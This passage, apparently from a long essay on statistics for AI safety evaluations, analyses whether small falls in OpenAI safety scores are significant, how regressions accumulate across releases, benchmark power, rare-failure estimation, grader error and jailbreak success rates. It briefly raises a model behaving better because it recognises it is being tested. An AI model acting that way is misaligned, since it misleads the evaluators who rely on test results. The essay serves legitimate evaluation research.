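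Overlap is too lenient a standard because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both scores were off by their full margins in opposite directions. If both scores have the same standard error, SE, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 SE apart. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is only 1.41 SE, and the difference is significant at 2.77 SE. Requiring separate intervals therefore lowers the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to about 0.006.

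Greenland and colleagues give an example with unequal standard errors. The 95 percent intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.03. If two 95 percent intervals don't overlap, however, the difference is significant.

Using the same prompts for both models widens the gap between the two standards. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as:

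SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two models' scores, and r is the correlation between their scores on individual prompts. The correlation is usually positive, because a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. If r is 0.5 and the two standard errors are equal, the difference is significant at 1.96 SE, half the distance that the overlap rule requires. Pairing halves the variance in that case. (Miller's own example puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

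OpenAI didn't publish the intervals for the bias test, so readers can't check its conclusion. If each score had a margin of ±0.0018, the intervals would overlap but the difference would still be significant, with an unpaired p-value of 0.026. With margins of ±0.0030, p would be 0.18 and the difference would not be significant, as OpenAI concluded. The older GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.0093, close to the new model's score, so GPT-5.3 Instant's low score may have been partly luck. OpenAI already has the data to check the difference directly with a paired test on the 600 prompts.

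### Emotional reliance

The score for emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", fell from 0.995 to 0.963. This means the unsafe rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.7 percent. OpenAI reports that the fall was not statistically significant but doesn't give the number of conversations or the test it used.

That can be correct even if the test covered a lot of text. In these evaluations another model plays a user over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy. Messages in the same conversation are not independent, because a model that has started to play the devoted companion will probably continue. How small a change the test can detect therefore depends mostly on the number of conversations, not the number of messages. Suppose each model produced 1,000 messages in 100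 conversations, and unsafe messages rose from 5 to 37. That would be very strong evidence of a regression if every message were independent, but weak evidence if the 37 came from only four conversations.

Pairing also helps less here than with fixed prompts. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so two conversations with the same opening can soon be about different things.

### OpenAI's case for the release

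OpenAI published all of these scores, including the unflattering ones, and it has reasons not to treat each fall as a regression. With eight separate tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 34 percent. A company that delayed a release after every three-prompt fall would often be reacting to noise. The prompts are also deliberately hard, so an unsafe rate of 19 percent on sexual content does not mean users see unsafe responses anywhere near that often.

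OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, but ChatGPT also has filters and monitors to protect users. OpenAI describes an extra filter meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users, and it further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes are under 18. On its hardest synthetic test of biological safety, adding automated monitors raised the score from 0.481 to 0.923. But OpenAI gives no scores with safeguards included for extremism or hate, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards would offset a decline in those areas.

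The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favor comes from trials with real users, where its safety review saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. Real traffic matters most, and a trial on a service as large as ChatGPT could in principle detect far smaller changes than a test with 53 prompts could. How reassuring the result is depends on how many relevant conversations OpenAI examined and how large an increase it could have detected, but the card includes neither figure. It also includes no trial results for extremism or hate. OpenAI promises to investigate why its offline and online results differ.

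### What later scores showed

In August, OpenAI scored the same two models again in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for their successors. *GPT-5.6* cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change over time. The two models' scores within this card can still be compared with each other.

| | May: GPT-5.3 Instant | May: GPT-5.5 Instant | August: GPT-5.3 Instant | August: GPT-5.5 Instant |
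|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.888 | 0.836 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.987 | 0.965 |

The fall in the hate score, the largest without an asterisk, disappeared completely, probably because the earlier grading was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April for the version of the model that reasons before answering, reports a similar fall in hate, from 0.943 to 0.868. OpenAI investigated and traced that score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. A larger sample of such prompts would have made the May fall statistically significant even though safety had not really declined, so someone has to read the responses as well as count them.

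The fall in sexual content stayed almost the same size, and most of the fall in emotional reliance remained. This suggests that the fall in emotional reliance was real even though it was not significant in May, but the two sets of conversations may overlap. The broader pattern across the 13 changes without an asterisk weakened. In August, eight of those comparisons favoured the old model, four favoured the new one and one was a tie, which could easily be chance.

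It is still unclear whether the fall on extremism was real. In the April card, the reasoning model's extremism score also fell, from 1.000 to 0.925, which would be four prompts out of 53. Adding those to the three from GPT-5.5 Instant gives seven responses that got worse and none that improved, with a p-value of 0.016. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the two models are closely related and probably answered the same prompts. In August, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.943, exactly what GPT-5.5 Instant had scored in May. The May fall had looked so clear because GPT-5.3 Instant's score was perfect at the time.

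## Gore scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6: small falls over several releases

The doubtful falls in GPT-5.5 Instant's scores came from comparing that model with its predecessor. A decline can also build up over several releases, with each model only slightly worse than the last. Such a decline might show up in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which gives scores for five generations of models that reason before answering. The newest is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released with two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

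| Model | Gore | Violent illicit behaviour | Nonviolent illicit behaviour | Extremism | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.800 | 0.955 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.916 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.877 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.831 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.966 |
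| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.708 | 0.934 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.600 | 0.952 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.585 | 0.940 | 0.993 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.944 | 0.974 |

OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier reasoning models, "with the exception of gore". Its gore policy prohibits graphic or gratuitously gory content. Helping someone commit violence falls under a separate category, violent illicit behaviour, so a gore failure is usually less dangerous than a failure in most other domains.

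### Eleven prompts in three steps

All seven gore scores match multiples of 1/65 after rounding, which suggests that the test has 65 prompts. The number of unsafe responses would then be 8 for GPT-5.2, 11 for GPT-5.4, 13 for GPT-5.5 and 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Comparison | Fall in the score | Extra unsafe responses | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.6 points | 3 | 0.25 |
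| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 3.1 points | 2 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2 points | 6 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 points | 11 | 0.001 |

The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts on which two models differ. They are the smallest possible values, calculated as if no response improved. Even so, neither of the first two falls could have been significant. The third could have been, but only if no response improved, because seven worse responses and one better give a p-value of 0.070.

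The total fall is much less sensitive to this. It stays significant unless GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to all eight prompts that GPT-5.2 had failed, in which case p would be 0.052.

The scores would fit a set of 130 prompts equally well. In that case, every count would double, and the smallest possible p-values for the three steps would be 0.031, 0.125 and 0.0005. The first fall might then have been significant on its own.

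Terra and Luna did worse than Sol, with 26 and 27 unsafe responses out of 65, about twice as many as GPT-5.5. Their smaller size alone is unlikely to explain this, because Terra scored higher than Sol in all seven other domains. Something about GPT-5.6 seems to have lowered gore scores in particular.

### The choice of starting point

The fall is eleven prompts only when measured from GPT-5.2, which had the best gore score of the five generations. GPT-5.1 scored 0.800, the same as GPT-5.5. No generation scored below GPT-5.1 until GPT-5.6, when Sol scored six prompts lower than GPT-5.5.

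GPT-5.2's high score may have been luck. If the four models before GPT-5.6 were equally safe and their responses were independent, we would expect the best of them to score nearly 5 points above their average, and GPT-5.2 scored 5.0 points above it. The p-value of 0.001 doesn't account for choosing the highest score as the starting point after seeing the results, so it overstates the evidence for a long decline. The evidence for a drop at GPT-5.6 is stronger, mainly because all three models show it.

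The score for violent illicit behaviour shows a similar pattern, although OpenAI did not single it out. It has fallen with every generation since GPT-5.2, from 0.975 to 0.934, so the unsafe rate has risen from 2.5 to 6.6 percent. If the domain had 300 prompts, a simple unpaired test would find no significant change at any of the three steps (the lowest p-value would be 0.065), but the total fall would have a p-value of about 0.02. Here too, the evidence is weaker if the comparison starts from GPT-5.1, which gives a p-value of 0.26.

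### How small declines accumulate

A developer who compares each model only with the one before it never tests the total change. Suppose that at each of four releases, 4 percent of 65 prompts are expected to go from a safe to an unsafe response, and none improve. The exact McNemar test detects a change only if at least six responses get worse, so it would detect the decline at any one release about 5 percent of the time, and at least once in the four releases about 17 percent of the time. Comparing the last model directly with the first on the same prompts would detect the total decline 96 percent of the time.

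Drug trials can go wrong in the same way. A drug that passes a non-inferiority trial may still be slightly worse than the existing one, and may then become the standard for testing the next. Suppose the first drug cures 80 percent of patients and each trial allows a loss of up to 5 points. Each of the next four drugs could pass against the one before it while the cure rate falls to almost 60 percent. At worst, the standard treatment ends up no better than a placebo. *Non-inferiority trials* (D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan, 2003) discusses this problem under the name biocreep.

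Biocreep is not inevitable, since some new drugs are better than the old ones. *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of trials and found that biocreep was rare, except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next.

A developer that releases a model whenever it finds no significant decline is more exposed to small losses adding up than a drug regulator is, because it sets no margin for how large a loss it will accept. With 65 prompts, five more unsafe responses than the previous model would lower the score by 7.7 points, but the difference could not be statistically significant. Four such releases would lower the score by 31 points.

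### Which model to compare with

The obvious remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. OpenAI's August scores for an updated GPT-5.6 Sol show that the choice of reference model can change the conclusion. The table gives the change in percentage points from three earlier ChatGPT models.

| Compared with | Gore | Sexual content | Self-harm, simulated conversations |
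|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | −4.7 | +2.6 | +8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | +16.1 | +7.8 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | −6.2 | −5.6 | −6.6 |

OpenAI compared Sol with the June update, the model it was replacing, and reported significant differences in all three domains. This was the strictest of the three comparisons. Sol would have looked like a large improvement over the original GPT-5.5 Instant.

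Declines also don't always accumulate from one release to the next. The gore score fell from 0.812 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.604 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant, then recovered to 0.797 in an update later in May.

Comparing a new model with an older one can also make a decline look milder. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the Instant version did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but still did better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant. Both comparisons are useful, but a developer that chooses the earlier model after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that makes the new model look good.

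Using the best past score as the reference would prevent that, but the best of many scores is partly luck. As the list of past models grows, a new model that is just as safe as the others becomes more likely to look like a regression. It is better to choose one reference model in advance and replace it only at set times.

A cumulative margin limits the total decline from a reference model, however many releases follow. If the margin is 5 points and five releases each lose one point, the margin allows no further decline. With GPT-5.1 as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol's measured fall of 9.2 points would exceed this margin.

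The gore test seems to have too few prompts to show that a model is within the 5-point margin. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1 have the same gore score, but if six responses got worse and six improved, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 10 points, too wide to rule out a decline of more than 5. Ruling that out would take about 280 prompts, even with equal scores.

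The Cochran–Armitage trend test, a standard method for proportions in ordered groups, also uses the models in between to check whether the unsafe rate tends to rise from one generation to the next. It gives a p-value of 0.09 for the five gore scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, or 0.014 without GPT-5.1. For the four generations before GPT-5.6, the p-value is 0.83, so there was no sign of an overall trend until then. These calculations ignore pairing, and accounting for it would probably lower the p-values somewhat. Like the cumulative comparison, a trend test is only trustworthy if the developer chose the starting point beforehand.

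### When the test changes too

These remedies all assume that the test stays the same, but OpenAI keeps revising its tests. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found biocreep to be a real danger in this situation, because the reference no longer means the same thing from one comparison to the next.

The effect can be as large as the declines in question. GPT-5.3 Instant's gore score fell from 0.867 in OpenAI's May card to 0.812 in the August card, and the original GPT-5.5 Instant's score fell from 0.703 to 0.604. The prompts had probably changed, since most of the August scores match multiples of 1/133 and not 1/65. GPT-5.6 Sol's August score is 16 points better than GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the same table, but only 6 points better than GPT-5.5 Instant's May score.

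Even scores in one table may not be fully comparable. GPT-5.5 had a low hate score in April, which OpenAI traced to permitted translation requests. In July its score was 1.000, while GPT-5.4's was still 0.943. OpenAI may have corrected the grading only for the newer models. If so, part of the apparent improvement in hate scores since GPT-5.1 comes from the grading change.

The reference model can also change. OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, so the model called "GPT-5.5" may differ slightly from one card to the next.

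A developer can deal with most of this by keeping an unchanged copy of the reference model and its responses. Regrading the old responses with the new grader shows how much of a change in the score comes from the grader or the policy. Running the old model on the new prompts shows how much comes from the dataset. Outsiders can rarely do either, so they depend on the developer to publish the results.

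### The baselines in the GPT-6 cards

OpenAI has continued to use recent models as its baseline. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and finds it on par or better across all safety evaluations. For gore, OpenAI itself had singled out GPT-5.6 Sol as worse than its predecessors, so matching it would not show that Astra had returned to the earlier models' scores. OpenAI also renamed its measure "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its responses.

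The evidence is better for teenagers. OpenAI separately tests how models behave with users under 18, with the extra protections for those users switched on. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six domains of that test, including gore.

Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed later that month. OpenAI calls them comparable to their GPT-5.6 counterparts and describes a fall in GPT-6 Sol's extremism score as not statistically significant. If the test still has about 53 prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol still fails two of them, GPT-6 Sol could fail seven, or 13 percent, without the difference being statistically significant. GPT-5.4 had failed none. For Luna, "comparable" could cover a wide range of gore scores, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.585 in July and its updated version scored 0.865 on the August test.

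More frequent releases give small declines more chances to accumulate. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a second Luna update that month, and a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, with GPT-6 Astra as its baseline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The new models scored about the same as Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended. Mowshowitz does not find this reassuring, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so similar scores would mean falling behind.

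An outside organisation can provide a longer record that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of baseline. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan runs its own benchmarks on new models from many developers and publishes every result. Two of these benchmarks cover jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, and each includes results for 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the prompts private so that developers cannot train on them.

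## How much eight red-team benchmarks can detect

Public benchmarks let outsiders check a developer's account of a new model, but a benchmark needs enough prompts to reveal a safety regression. In July 2026, Kaur calculated what eight widely used safety benchmarks can detect. Kaur assumed that one model responds unsafely to 1 percent of prompts and another to 0.5 percent, because safety reports often claim a 50 percent reduction. A regression is an increase in unsafe responses, so the last column below adds the power to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 percent.

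| Test set | Prompts | Power to detect a halving (1% to 0.5%) | Power to detect a doubling (1% to 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | about 23% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | about 32% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | about 38% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | about 85% |

Kaur's figures come from simulated tests. The figures for a doubling come from a standard formula, explained below, and are probably a little too high for the smaller sets.

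The benchmarks at the two ends of this range are of little use for measuring harmful responses. For XSTest, Kaur counts the 250 harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist of harmful requests, but either would miss a doubling of the unsafe rate about two times in three.

The 1 percent rate is an assumption, since developers publish few usable figures for their best models. At an unsafe rate of 8 percent, which Kaur uses for common harms, four of the eight benchmarks have at least 80 percent power to detect a halving of that rate.

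### How many prompts a comparison needs

The number of prompts per model needed to tell two unsafe rates apart is approximately:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true unsafe rates. The value of z_α depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and z_β on the power. A one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction only, has z_α = 1.645 at the 5 percent level, and 80 percent power gives z_β = 0.842. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent:

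n = 6.18 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 3,679

This is Kaur's figure. A two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model.

Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 percent takes about 1,800 prompts per model, or 2,300 with a two-sided test. This is fewer than a halving requires because the gap between the rates is twice as large. The larger gap divides the required number by four, while the greater random variation in the results only doubles it. Rarer failures require many more prompts, with a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 percent taking about 18,500.

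These numbers apply to each domain that a developer checks separately. With ten domains, the developer would need 18,000 prompts per version to detect an increase from 1 to 2 percent in any one of them, and HarmBench has 400 in total.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it underestimates how many prompts are needed when the expected number of unsafe responses is small. For the rise from 2 to 10 percent in the earlier ten-domain example, it gives about 135 prompts per version with a two-sided test, whereas Fisher's exact test requires about 160. The formula also leaves out the benefit of pairing, which *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, can estimate by simulation.

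### No unsafe responses in 100 prompts

Many safety tests produce no unsafe responses in a domain at all. The result still leaves room for a substantial unsafe rate, and the limit is easy to derive. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

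The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is known as the rule of three.

| Prompts, all with safe responses | 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

GPT-5.3 Instant's perfect extremism score probably corresponds to the row for 53 prompts.

Suppose a developer divides 100 prompts equally among ten domains and sees no unsafe responses. The upper bound on the unsafe rate is 3 percent for the whole test but 26 percent for each domain. The two bounds are consistent because a domain with an unsafe rate of 26 percent and a tenth of the prompts adds only 2.6 points to the overall rate. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence in all ten domain bounds at once has to raise each to about 41 percent.

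Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody experienced in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The rule gives an upper bound on the rates the trial could not rule out, so it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. Both questions apply to a model's perfect score, where thoroughness depends on the grader.

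### What a clean run is worth

An upper bound shows which unsafe rates remain plausible, but not how much a result should change someone's mind. Kaur measures that with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a model's risk is elevated if its unsafe rate is p and acceptable if the rate is half of p. For a clean run, meaning n prompts without an unsafe response, the ratio is:

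likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and p = 1 percent, a clean run has a probability of 0.5 percent if the risk is elevated and 7.4 percent if it is acceptable, so it is about 14 times as likely if the risk is acceptable. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should give elevated risk a probability of about 7 percent after a clean run.

The next table repeats the calculation for rarer harms and adds the case of exactly one unsafe response. In every row, the probability of elevated risk starts at 50 percent.

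| Elevated rate, compared with half of it | After a clean run of 520 prompts | After one unsafe response in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

A clean run is less informative when the harm is rarer, because even the riskier model would probably have passed. One unsafe response is more informative. In the last row, it raises the probability that the model is the riskier one from 50 to 66 percent, while a clean run barely changes it.

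Kaur calculates the rate at which one failure and a clean run carry equal evidence. When the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, this happens at roughly 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. That is 0.13 percent for a set of 520 prompts and about 0.7 percent for a domain with 100. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and the clean run is stronger above it.

Kaur correctly describes the clean run as "outweighing" a single failure above this point, but the word may suggest that the two results always conflict. At an elevated rate of 1 percent, we would expect about five unsafe responses in 520, so seeing only one is also evidence for the safer model. The two results conflict, with the clean run providing the stronger evidence, only at elevated rates between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

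### Common harms and very rare ones

Kaur mainly argues that safety benchmarks are more useful than their critics think, provided the harm is common enough. Comparing two models takes far more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's unsafe rate. If the true rate is 1 percent, a run of 299 prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of producing no unsafe responses, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. With 458 prompts, a run with no unsafe responses multiplies the odds that the risk is acceptable by ten. AdvBench is large enough for both results.

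However, a model with an unsafe rate of 0.5 percent, which is acceptable here, would produce a clean run on AdvBench only 7 percent of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1 percent would produce one 59 percent of the time. In practice, a perfect score can only certify models much safer than the limit. For the others, the developer needs a confidence interval around the number of failures.

How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator should require a clean run of 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

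Testing for very rare harms takes an impractical number of prompts. Kaur sets the largest feasible test at 100,000 independent prompts. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even a test of that size with no failures would not shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, but argues that developers should support safety claims about such harms with other kinds of evidence.

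Rare failures can matter when a chatbot is widely used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a behaviour that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Ways to estimate rare failures

Kaur's limit applies to tests that send independent prompts and count failures, and researchers have developed methods that use each response more efficiently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They collect responses to a request from a deliberately less safe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and then correct for the difference:

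estimated rate = average of [ probability under the real model / probability under the less safe model ] × [ 1 if harmful, 0 if not ]

A harmful response that the real model would almost never write therefore gets very little weight in the estimate. With 500 responses, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of harmful responses of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed a tenth to a twentieth as many responses as ordinary sampling.

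This weakens Kaur's conclusion for developers, who have the access to model weights that the method requires. But even a very precise estimate for one prompt is little evidence about a whole domain, because small changes in wording can change the rate enormously. In one case, a harmless-looking rewording raised the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent.

Angell and colleagues also used estimates for some prompts to predict the worst rate among others, with good results. Their prompts were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. They divided these prompts at random, so most requests probably appeared in both the data used to make the prediction and the data used to test it. Predicting failures on new kinds of requests would be harder.

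Liu and colleagues' method generates many responses in stages and, at each stage, continues more of those that seem to be heading toward the rare failure. It weights each response so that the final estimate is still correct on average. The method doesn't need a less safe model, but it too works on one prompt at a time, and the version they tested uses the model's internal data.

Outsiders have fewer options, but one method needs only a model's responses, in some cases as few as 200. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, where they used artificially generated prompts and measured excessively long and repetitive output rather than harmful content. They caution that their rates do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in actual use. Replaying real conversations gives a closer estimate, but they note that it also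 becomes imprecise for very rare behaviour.

### Tests that need only a few trials

A more discriminating test can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur's example is a red-team campaign in which an expert keeps trying to obtain a harmful response. Suppose such campaigns succeed against 90 percent of models with elevated risk and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against one with elevated risk. Two independent failures are 81 times as likely, and three are 729 times as likely. A fixed set of prompts used to distinguish an unsafe response rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 safe responses to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign.

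A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough if campaigns succeed almost as often against acceptable ones. If the rates were 90 percent and 85 percent, five failures in a row would favor the model being acceptable by a factor of less than eight, which is weaker evidence than a single failure of the better campaign. All these rates are invented, and measuring real ones would require reference models known to be unsafe or acceptable. Hardly any developers publish such measurements.

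A developer looking for a regression can use the previous version as the acceptable model and could use a copy with weakened safety training as the unsafe one. The comparison would only be informative if the copy failed in much the same way as a model with a real regression, and if the new version did not behave better because it recognised the test.

Trials are also easy to overcount. If an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last response, those prompts make up one trial, not 100 independent ones. For a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different expert, or at least without using anything learned from the first.

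### Prompts that resemble each other

The same problem affects fixed benchmarks, whose writers often produce many prompts from one template. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective number of prompts = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones. Neither the group size nor the correlation was measured on AdvBench, and Kaur found no developer that reported the information needed to calculate the effect for its own tests. Repeated responses to one prompt need a similar correction.

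The correction is approximate for a run with no unsafe responses. With 153 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2 percent. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the unsafe rate vary between groups. Under the same assumptions, it gives a bound of about 1.2 percent, still about twice the 0.57 percent for independent prompts.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small, which means the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

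Failures can also cluster on particular details of a prompt. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems. On one problem, 82 percent of a model's errors involved the same fraction, two-sevenths. A hand-written test could easily leave out such a detail and so miss the failures. Once evaluators have found a cluster, they can sample it more heavily and correct for that in the estimate. In the best case this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156, though nobody has shown that safety failures cluster as strongly as these maths errors.

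### When the grader makes mistakes

In Kaur's calculations, the "unsafe rate" is the share of responses the grader flags. A stricter grader would flag more and could make a rare category common enough to measure. But the extra cases would mostly be milder, so a developer would have to show that they predict the severe failures it is worried about.

Graders also make mistakes. Their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses they flag, and their false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses they flag by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relationship:

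measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones. When the true unsafe rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the measured rate rises only from 2.9 to 3.8 percent. By the sample-size formula, detecting that increase takes about 5,100 prompts per model, instead of the 1,800 needed with a perfect grader. Missed failures also weaken the evidence from a run with no flags. If the grader catches only half of all unsafe responses, 100 prompts without a flag give an upper bound of 6 percent on the unsafe rate instead of 3 percent.

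Feng and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a small set of human-labelled responses, then make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. In their simulations, this could work better than using the human labels alone, but only if the grader was accurate enough. Their main simulated example has 100 human labels and a failure limit of 25 percent. If 1 percent of responses were unsafe, 100 labelled responses would contain about one unsafe response, far too few to estimate how many the grader misses. A developer would have to add known unsafe responses, ideally ones similar to what the new model writes.

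### When attack success rates are comparable

Red-team studies often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful response. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless. They consider a comparison sound only if the two rates describe quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

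Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study that broke the first condition. It reported success rates of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for an older one, but the first rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. If each response had only a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

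The second condition fails if the prompts or the grader are unsuitable. In another benchmark, ten prompts were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. With a rule-based grader, one attack succeeded 40 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 percent against Claude Haiku. With a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 36 percent for Sonnet and 64 percent for Haiku.

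Kaur accepts these criticisms but disagrees that they make benchmarks almost worthless. Two versions of one model are easier to compare than two attacks from different studies, because the developer can use the same prompts, number of attempts and grader for both versions.

Even when both versions are scored by the same grader, the comparison can be unfair, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. Suppose both versions have a true unsafe rate of 1 percent and the grader catches 90 percent of each version's unsafe responses. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the old version's safe responses and 1.5 percent of the new version's, perhaps because the new one gives longer explanations for its refusals, the measured rates will be 1.4 and 2.4 percent. With 1,800 prompts per version, a one-sided test would report a regression about 71 percent of the time, and a larger sample would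 make this false alarm more likely. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each model, which means having people check some of the responses it passed as well as those it flagged.

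## A ten-prompt refusal test that reported a false regression

Small tests can also show regressions that are not there. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their research on self-training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for three rounds on its own solutions to maths problems, then checked whether it had become less likely to refuse harmful requests. On a test of ten requests, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points. The result was easy to believe because other researchers had already found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

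A 10-point fall in the refusal rate on ten prompts is equivalent to one prompt going from always refused to never refused. The rate also went up and down between training rounds, which suggested noise.

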